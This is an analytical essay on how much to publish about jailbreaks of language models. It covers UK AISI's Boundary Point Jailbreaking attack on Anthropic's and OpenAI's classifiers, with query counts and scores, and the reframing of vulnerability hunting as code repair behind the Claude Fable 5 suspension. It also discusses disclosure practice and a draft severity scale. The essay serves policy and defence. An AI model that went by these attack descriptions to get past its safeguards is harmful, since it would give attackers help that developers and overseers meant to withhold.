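UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 is a better case for comparing what a developer and a tester publish about a jailbreak. OpenAI's card reports that the jailbreak took six hours of expert work and that the retest failed. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's own publication covers both the jailbreak and tests of what the model can do without its safeguards. The institute also warns that the simulated networks in those tests were easier than many real targets because they lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

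OpenAI's playbook, published a month after the card, describes the custom harness. Readers need all three documents to judge how serious the jailbreak was, and may still not know whether the six hours included building the harness. If they did, a skilled attacker could build a working tool from scratch in a day.

### What rarely becomes public

Developers seldom list the weaknesses they have not fixed. Besides the exceptions in the table, the contents page of an Anthropic risk report lists a section on highly effective universal jailbreaks that are already public, with evidence about how available they are and whether the company has dealt with them. These are the easiest weaknesses to discuss because anyone can already look them up.

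Redactions are harder to assess. METR and Redwood told readers that OpenAI could redact their summary of the 2026 pilot. Developers don't mark in their cards where they have shortened a tester's findings, so readers can't tell whether a two-sentence account is the full result or was cut from twenty pages.

If a developer refused to let a tester publish, the refusal would leave even less evidence, because terms like OpenAI's also stop the tester from describing the contract. We therefore can't infer much about how often developers refuse from the lack of known cases.

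Developers and testers also publish little about tests that outsiders proposed and developers declined. In a rare exception, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's embedded assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google to decide when to involve them. If Google turned down an outside team, readers of the model card would have no way to know.

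Testers sometimes run out of time, and this too can go unreported. The Astra card, however, includes UK AISI's statement that the institute could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Without that statement, a reader might have taken the institute's findings as a full assessment.

### The developers' reasons and the critics' answer

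The strongest reason for secrecy is that details help attackers. OpenAI withholds the scenarios it uses to test its biological safeguards because describing how someone might build a weapon could be dangerous, but it has shared them with selected outsiders for feedback. OpenAI's review of testers' reports for accuracy also has some merit, since testers can make mistakes about a system they have seen for only a few weeks.

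Developers also decide that some models don't need a full report. According to Fortune, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model, and Google planned to publish a fuller report only once per model family. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune replied that specialised versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. This matters for jailbreaks because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

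Developers have a good security reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a weak one to withhold the number of hours it took to find. Publishing that a named firm tested a model for 300 hours, reported nine weaknesses and confirmed the repair of seven would tell customers a lot and give attackers almost no help. The developer might worry that disclosing two unrepaired weaknesses would encourage attackers to keep looking, but determined attackers already assume that weaknesses exist.

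Mowshowitz suggests that known testers could confirm the basic facts of a developer's account on release day and publish their more careful reports later. He adds that they could at least say they had no overwhelming objection to the release. This would take little extra work, although testers who had only a few days might reasonably hesitate to give even that much reassurance.

Independent scoring puts some pressure on developers to publish more, and it can reveal missing tests that developers have little reason to disclose. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, including Meta and xAI. It credited Anthropic with running its final safety evaluations on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but noted that neither Anthropic nor outsiders had tested the model for chemical risks.

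The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, has strict rules that would suit red teaming. On questions about training data, it gave OpenAI no credit for stating that its pipeline included "rigorous filtering", because the phrase contained no real information. To earn a point for letting outsiders inspect its data, a developer must normally name at least one outsider that is financially independent of it. If the same rule applied to jailbreak tests, testing by the four unnamed firms that tested Astra would not earn a point. Testing by Gray Swan, which OpenAI pays, probably wouldn't either, but testing by UK AISI would.

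The scorecard also gives developers credit on some questions for saying exactly what they cannot disclose and why. Developers could do the same in system cards without making any attack easier. For each outside test, they would state how many findings they withheld, whether the tester agreed with the summary, and which proposed tests they turned down.

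## How much of an attack to publish

Someone who finds a jailbreak and has not signed a confidentiality agreement has to decide how much to tell the public. They can say nothing, publish the full attack, or warn people about the weakness without showing how to exploit it.

### From a warning to a working prompt

Suppose a university team finds a universal jailbreak that gets past a model's biological safeguards. The table lists what the team could reveal, from least to most useful to an attacker.

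| What the team reveals | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | A reason to test harder | Very little, since determined attackers already assume it |
| The system affected | Its customers know to be careful | A target |
| The success rate | A sense of urgency, and a baseline for judging a fix | A sense of whether the target is worth the effort |
| The class of attack | Other developers can check their own systems for it | A direction to search in |
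| The method | They can reproduce the attack and work on a general defence | Instructions that a skilled person can follow |
| The code | They can test cheaply and exactly | Most of the skill they would otherwise need |
| Working prompts | They can see at once whether a system is vulnerable | An attack that anyone can use the same day |

This order may no longer hold a year after publication. The prompts are the most dangerous part at first, but a developer can often block them quickly. The method may stay dangerous for longer, because someone who understands it can write new prompts.

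An author can also share different amounts of detail with different people. The model's developer needs the working prompts to reproduce the attack. A rival developer may need only the method, and a journalist needs neither the prompts nor the method.

### An attack on the strongest classifiers

UK AISI had to decide how much to publish about Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack it announced in February 2026. The attack beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers and had found only one fully universal jailbreak.

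Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, tested the attack on biological misuse questions that they had not used to develop it. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the post that accompanied the paper, gives these results:

| Target | Average score | Best score in 50 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, attack alone | 25.5% | 39.9% |
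| Anthropic's classifiers, attack with basic extra prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Without the attack, the score against Anthropic's classifiers was 0%. The two companies' question sets differed slightly, so the table doesn't show whose classifiers are better.

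Running the attack cost about $330 for 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and about $210 for 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. But developing it took months of research, and the institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary user would have set off many flags and probably lost the account.

### What the institute released and why

The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both reproduced it with the institute's help and began work on mitigations. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

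The public paper outlines the method and gives one example from a much simpler test setting. Davies and colleagues left out significant algorithmic detail, all of the code, and the attack strings that worked on the two companies' systems. They then watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public version, and concluded that doing so would still require substantial research. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with assistance.

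Watching the engineers was the best part of this procedure, because people who already know how an attack works are poor judges of how easily an outsider could fill the gaps in a description. But the check only showed how hard that was at the time, and the paper will stay public as AI coding tools improve.

Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing:

- The attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so a developer can't remove it with a single patch, and people who defend other kinds of AI system should know about it.
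- The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar.
- The results point to a specific improvement, which is to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

The first reason can also support publishing less, because attackers have longer to use published details of a weakness that developers can't patch. Its strength as a reason to publish depends on how many defenders outside the two companies needed the warning, and the institute doesn't estimate this.

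The second reason is a judgement about attackers that outsiders can't check. An idea can be natural and the attack still take months to develop if the implementation is hard. In that case, the institute published the idea, which attackers would probably have reached anyway, and withheld the implementation, which takes months.

The third reason is the strongest, but it doesn't justify everything the institute released. A developer can decide to monitor patterns across requests after learning only that the attack takes hundreds of thousands of queries and sets off many flags. The outline mainly helps researchers who want to study the weakness or design better classifiers. So publishing the result seems well justified, and publishing the outline less clearly so.

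### Three months later

In May 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well the attack still worked. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to put 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models. Anthropic's latest deployed classifier missed 92% to 100% of the resulting exchanges.

The test scored one exchange at a time, and the institute had warned that defences that work this way would struggle. A system that monitors whole accounts might still have stopped an attacker long before the attack was ready, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic's mitigations had failed.

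That defence depends on linking accounts that belong to the same attacker. Suppose the classifier flags one query in ten and the developer bans an account after 100 flags. An attacker who sends 660,000 queries would have 660 accounts banned. Needing that many accounts would stop most people, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who already automate registering and rotating accounts to get around limits on AI services. Banning accounts one by one may therefore not be enough.

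### What other authors held back

Other researchers have drawn the line in different places, and what they withheld was sometimes less important than what they released.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested an automated attacker on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and jailbroke them in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and notified none of the companies, saying the techniques were already known. But he lists the attacking model, which writes such prompts, among his releases. He built it because ordinary models made poor attackers. In his early experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. A malicious user would face the same refusals, so the released model may be more useful to them than the withheld prompts.

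The decision to notify no one is also hard to defend. Developers may know about a technique without knowing that it still works on their newest model. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt. The companies would presumably have wanted to know that, and emailing them would have taken little effort.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic with technical reports on January 21, 2026. They also released their code and a library of attack templates, which they describe as "desensitized", with a placeholder in place of each harmful request. They encrypted the models' harmful answers so that only reviewers could read them.

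Removing the harmful requests protects readers from offensive text but does little to hinder attackers, who already know what they want to ask but lack the template. Notifying developers would have helped more if the release had waited for fixes, but disclosure was still under way when the researchers submitted the paper.

*BreakFun* (2025) has a similar problem. It withholds runnable code and uncensored outputs, but its appendices contain the prompts and settings needed to rebuild every result. Other researchers can therefore check the results themselves, but a competent programmer could also replace the missing code. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) takes a more useful approach. It defends full disclosure in principle but shares its jailbreak templates only with verified researchers. Specialists can then check the work without the templates being released to everyone, provided that somebody vets the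 applicants properly.

In Anthropic's own paper, Zhu and colleagues reused 28 of other people's jailbreaks, taken from the company's bounty programme, outside red-teaming organisations and academic papers. They described each briefly and left out the templates. The research is valuable, partly because most academic studies have no access to attacks by experienced red teamers. But the bounty's confidentiality terms let Anthropic choose which lessons the public learned from the participants' work.

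### What publication adds to a private report

Much of the benefit that people attribute to publishing an attack comes from telling the developer about it. Anthropic and OpenAI learned about Boundary Point Jailbreaking weeks before the public did, and they could have built the same mitigations even if the paper had never appeared. The case for publishing therefore depends on what everyone else gains.

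Other defenders are one group that benefits from publication. A bank that uses a classifier to protect its chatbot would not have been on the institute's list of companies to notify. It can't defend against a class of attack it has never heard of, and it may have bought the classifier because of the 3,700-hour record.

Publishing an attack can also correct testers' false confidence. Davies and colleagues point out that when a weak attack finds nothing, testers may wrongly conclude that the system has no weaknesses. For example, the two versions of Shade gave very different results for Claude Opus 5 in coding. Someone who reads about a stronger attack learns to distrust the older result, but needs the method or the code to run the stronger test.

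Readers also need some way to check what they're told. In his talk on the state of jailbreaks, Davies says the evidence looks confusing from outside, because social media posts make models seem very easy to break while some companies' papers make them seem hard to break. Such claims are easier to settle when the author publishes code. If the author withholds everything, readers have to take the claim on trust.

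The institute used confirmation from developers as a partial substitute for releasing code. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed the attack, and neither had much reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. This works well when the developer cooperates, but if the developer disputes the finding, an independent laboratory would have to reproduce the attack in private.

The argument about pressure on developers starts from the poor response that some reports to them receive. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one case. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, and received no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual safety researchers at addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers, and one replied. OpenAI thanked them and passed the findings to the relevant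 teams. The researchers held back their findings to give both companies time, and the paper appeared in September.

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a documented warning could later help prove the company negligent. They don't show that this was xAI's reason.

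These cases are good reasons to publish something, but they don't require an author to publish the attack. Stating that a company has ignored a report of a universal jailbreak for six months would embarrass the company and give attackers almost no help. An author who needs to put more pressure on the company could let an independent expert confirm that the jailbreak still works. Publishing the prompts would be the last resort, and it is hard to think of a case that would justify it for biological weapons.

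### Attacks that outlast the warning

The main objection to publishing a method is that many jailbreaks can't be fully patched. The cipher-attack researchers call findings like theirs "inherently complex to fix". Google makes a related point in explaining why it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

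Anthropic's data partly supports both sides. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected got almost nothing past the current classifier, including the universal attack that Gray Swan's founders helped publish in 2023. A few others still worked fairly often, although the models usually gave noticeably worse answers when they were used. Boundary Point Jailbreaking still worked nearly every time. An author therefore can't assume that a published attack will stay dangerous or that it will become less effective. The developer is best placed to find out, which is another reason to ask before publishing.

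Attacks may also transfer to other companies' models, as the ones that broke Claude Opus 4.5 did in Gray Swan's second competition. If an author notifies one company and publishes after that company's fix, the prompts may still work on several competitors' models. Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Sometimes an attack method transfers between systems but the specific attack strings don't. The institute used the same technique to develop separate attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Withholding only the strings protects those two systems for a while, but it does less to protect a third company, because an attacker could use the technique to develop a new attack on its classifier.

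A jailbreak can also become more useful after publication, because a later model could give better answers under the same attack if its safeguards still fail to block it. Complicated jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, since the model has to work through the disguise as well as the question. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss on biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. Under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

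Combining old techniques can also create new attacks. One of Gleave's studies found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Each technique, considered alone, may have seemed harmless enough to publish. The study also weakens the case for keeping such techniques secret, since anyone can already find them and developers have had time to test the combinations.

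The newest worry is that AI could fill in the details an author leaves out. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable programs so that researchers can compare attacks fairly. Its creators acknowledge that this may make misuse easier by reducing the engineering work. If such systems become good enough, an outline of an attack will be almost as useful to an attacker as its code.

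That doesn't yet mean that anyone can rebuild an attack from an incomplete paper. Many jailbreak papers contain everything needed to reproduce their attacks, but Davies and colleagues deliberately left details out. They used human engineers for their check, and a current coding agent might get a different result. Authors could test this before publishing by giving an agent the draft, a practice classifier and a fixed budget. If the agent produces a working attack, the draft reveals too much.

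### How far the comparison with software goes

People in computer security have argued about similar questions for decades. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes them to every affected company and arranges publication after a fix, so no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

The British authorities think part of this approach suits AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI think bounties for bypassing safeguards could be useful in the way vulnerability disclosure is for software. In both fields, the finder knows about a danger that only the company can remove.

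The comparison is weakest at the end of the process, because a jailbreak that has been fixed may work again after a small change of wording. A rule of publishing after the fix therefore doesn't give the finder a clear date. OpenAI's former 90-day aim didn't give one either.

Software companies also need to tell customers about flaws, because many customers must install the update themselves. People who use Claude or ChatGPT have nothing to install, which weakens one of the traditional reasons for publishing details. But it also makes publication safer once a fix is ready, because the developer can update every user at once. In ordinary software, attackers study published flaws and look for machines whose owners haven't updated.

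Prompt injection is closer to the software case, since customers can protect themselves. A company that learns its email agent is vulnerable can stop the agent from sending attachments until the developer fixes the problem. The company needs to know which product is affected and what the attack can achieve, but it doesn't need the planted text.

How much to publish also depends on how many companies are affected. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". People who work in software security have some experience with such problems, because many products can share one faulty component. Unlike a bounty run by a single developer, CERT/CC was set up to handle these cases.

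Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would grade each report, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the finder publish after a limited period. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers being willing to respond.

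The two authors propose that confidentiality agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. This seems about right. The first four rows of the table give the public most of what it needs, and a deadline for publishing that information would keep developers from suppressing a finding. Researchers could withhold the method until the developer has a fix and somebody has retested it. If no fix is possible, researchers should have to show that other defenders need the method enough to justify the risk of publishing it.

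Anthropic already accepts something like this for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that people who submit them for Claude Fable 5 don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers. Participants in the company's biological bounty don't have these freedoms.

### Have attackers used published jailbreaks?

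Attackers have copied public jailbreak prompts, but there is little public evidence that the prompts helped them much, and even less that anyone has used an advanced attack from a research paper in a crime.

The clearest case is Google's analysis of misuse of its Gemini chatbot in January 2025. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen a "handful" of low-effort attempts with publicly known jailbreak prompts. In one, a state-linked or similarly persistent hacking group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added basic coding requests. Gemini supplied a simple program to convert data from one format to another, then refused a related request. Any programmer could write such a program in minutes. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google also found that the attackers had failed to develop new techniques.

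Attackers had become more ambitious by May 2026, but the jailbreaks that Google Threat Intelligence Group describes were still simple. Hackers made requests look legitimate by giving Gemini a false role or a cover story. A piece of Android malware used a similar trick in its built-in instructions to the model. People have known about role-play jailbreaks for years, so these cases are hard to attribute to any particular publication.

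The security company Bitsight thinks criminals are moving beyond copied prompts. Its *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes repeatable routines in which attackers disguise requests, switch between models, test what works and try again. These routines are closer to how researchers work, and they suggest that some criminals could use a published method. Bitsight's observations may be right, but it sells threat intelligence and benefits when customers worry about such trends.

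Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention more alarming reports, including one that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and planning attacks. They also say Russian cybercriminals use jailbreaks. If these reports are accurate, dangerous people find jailbreaks useful. But the reports don't establish where the jailbreaks came from, or whether the groups would have managed without published research.

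The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring. Developers can easily recognise a famous prompt pasted unchanged, but an attacker who adapts a method from a paper would look like any other. Safeguards are also least likely to flag the most successful attacks. And most of the known cases involve hacking, where a simple cover story often works because defenders ask similar questions. Attackers with easy options have little reason to spend months on something like Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would face stronger safeguards and might have more reason to try such a method, so we can infer little about that risk from the lack of evidence in cybercrime.

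Developers could produce much better evidence from the logs they already keep. When a researcher publishes a jailbreak, the developer could search for that attack and close variants in the three months before and after, then report how many accounts tried it and how many got a harmful answer. Many attempts before publication would suggest that attackers had found the jailbreak on their own. A sharp rise in attempts afterwards, some of them successful, would be the first direct measurement of harm from publication.

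## Rating a jailbreak's severity and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer, and sometimes a government, has to decide how urgently to respond. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached very different conclusions about one report, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Based on the company's own findings, the jailbreak behind the suspension would get the lowest rating.

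### From launch to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Alongside it, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

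According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations red-teamed the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Fable 5's model card as reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work over many exchanges within days.

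The two accounts are compatible if UK AISI's jailbreak was narrow or if Anthropic fixed it before launch, but CNAS doesn't say whether either was the case. The total number of hours doesn't settle the question, because a strong team may quickly find a jailbreak that weaker teams miss in much longer testing.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Broadly, the researchers presented the work as ordinary code repair instead of a search for security weaknesses. The US government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

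At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

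CNAS describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without cutting off its American users. But the checks would do little to contain a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one.

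On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations that it and Anthropic had vetted. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day with a new classifier.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The government has published little about its reasoning. CNAS reports that the administration described a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, but was not certain.

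Officials had some reason to worry about even a narrow jailbreak. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* cites a claim that the NSA used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If outsiders can get past those safeguards in three days, an official might reasonably fear that a broader jailbreak will follow. This supports a short pause to find out how broadly the technique works.

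Anthropic objected to the standard the government had applied. It had never promised to stop every jailbreak. Its strategy was to keep easily found jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. It required 30-day retention of customer data on Fable 5 for this monitoring. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly every new release by every frontier developer. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

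The most important factual question was whether the technique gave attackers anything new. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried could also produce the demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

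This is good evidence that the outputs in the report added no harm beyond what anyone could already get, but weaker evidence about the technique. If Amazon's researchers used code containing only flaws that weaker models can find, those models would match all of their results, and the comparison wouldn't show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes used the flaws in the report. A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 is known to find.

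Anthropic also gave a copy of the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that Fable 5 had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it, and that the researchers then did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Anthropic did not pay her, which makes her opinion more credible than the company's own, but it did choose her. She was also judging a written report, so she could not determine how well the technique would work on harder code.

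Willison also quotes the argument that defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that a developer cannot remove this ability from a model without making it worse at repairing software. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a safeguard that blocked all vulnerability finding would block much ordinary programming.

The demonstration exploit is harder to dismiss as routine. Anthropic's later description of its safeguards divides cyber requests into four groups:

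- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and exploit development, which the classifiers should also block for now.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers block a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which they block only by mistake.

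Anthropic also states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that shows how to exploit a flaw seems to fall into that category, even though Anthropic describes the episode as an intrusion into the safety margin. A small model could write the same code, so the practical harm was probably slight. But Amazon's researchers were right to report it, because the safeguards let through something close to what Anthropic says they should stop.

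### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks similar attacks.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the directive. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to take the model away from everyone. But this account comes from the company whose safeguards were tested, and it doesn't include the number of hours, the methods or any success rate. It also doesn't show how much the new classifier improved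 on the old one.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, but even a small increase would affect many people. For example, if programmers sent a million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking an extra 0.5% would interrupt 5,000 more of them.

Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated the attack could still get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them, so the new classifier probably did little to prevent misuse of the flaws that had caused the alarm. It would mainly help against harder requests that Fable 5 could fulfill but Opus 4.8 couldn't. Anthropic has not published results for those.

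SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports another alleged jailbreak from the same week as Amazon's. An AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to the article. On June 12, Anthropic said that every disclosure it had received involved either entirely harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos.

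Fable 5 did well in independent testing later in the summer. In July, FAR.AI combined public techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 searching.

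FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it used a basic set of public techniques and left out the strongest known attacks. The result supports Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 take substantial resources to develop, but it provides little evidence about narrow ones like Amazon's, which FAR.AI was not looking for.

### How the draft scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that once people accept that they will never fully solve a class of problem, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can choose what to respond to first.

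In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. One of them is Amazon. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
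| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

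The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns hacking expertise. The score falls if a model produces a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, because the attacker still needs that expert. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could help a professional hacker a great deal and still require a specialist to operate it.

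The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "informational", to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In Anthropic's examples, reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an example of a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

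If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. In all other cases, raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if they think the sum underestimates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick way to stop the attack or because the attack becomes worse when combined with another unresolved problem.

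The second rule sensibly guards against developers playing down embarrassing findings. But the first rule leaves a gap, because a developer that scores capability gain at zero doesn't have to score the other three axes. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. An official who suspected that the technique enabled more than that would have to challenge the capability gain score. It is also unclear whether a rater could raise the rating of a CJS-0 jailbreak that became dangerous when combined with another.

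### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a very widely used logging tool. In its hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

In the first version of the example, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. It gives an attacker a way into undefended computers all over the world, so its capability gain is high and it gets a serious rating.

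In the second version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both versions, and only the publicly available tools have changed.

The earlier date also shows why raters need the power to raise a level. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth. If it was also unreliable and hard to discover, its total score could be low even though it had exposed one of the most dangerous flaws in recent history. Anthropic allows for this by listing a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is narrow.

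### How publication changes the rating

Suppose two teams find the same jailbreak. One reports it privately to the developer, which trusts the team to keep it secret, and the other posts it online. The privately reported jailbreak can score zero on discoverability, while the posted one gets the maximum score. If capability gain is above zero, the posted one has a higher total and may reach a higher severity level, even though the prompt and the model's answers are identical.

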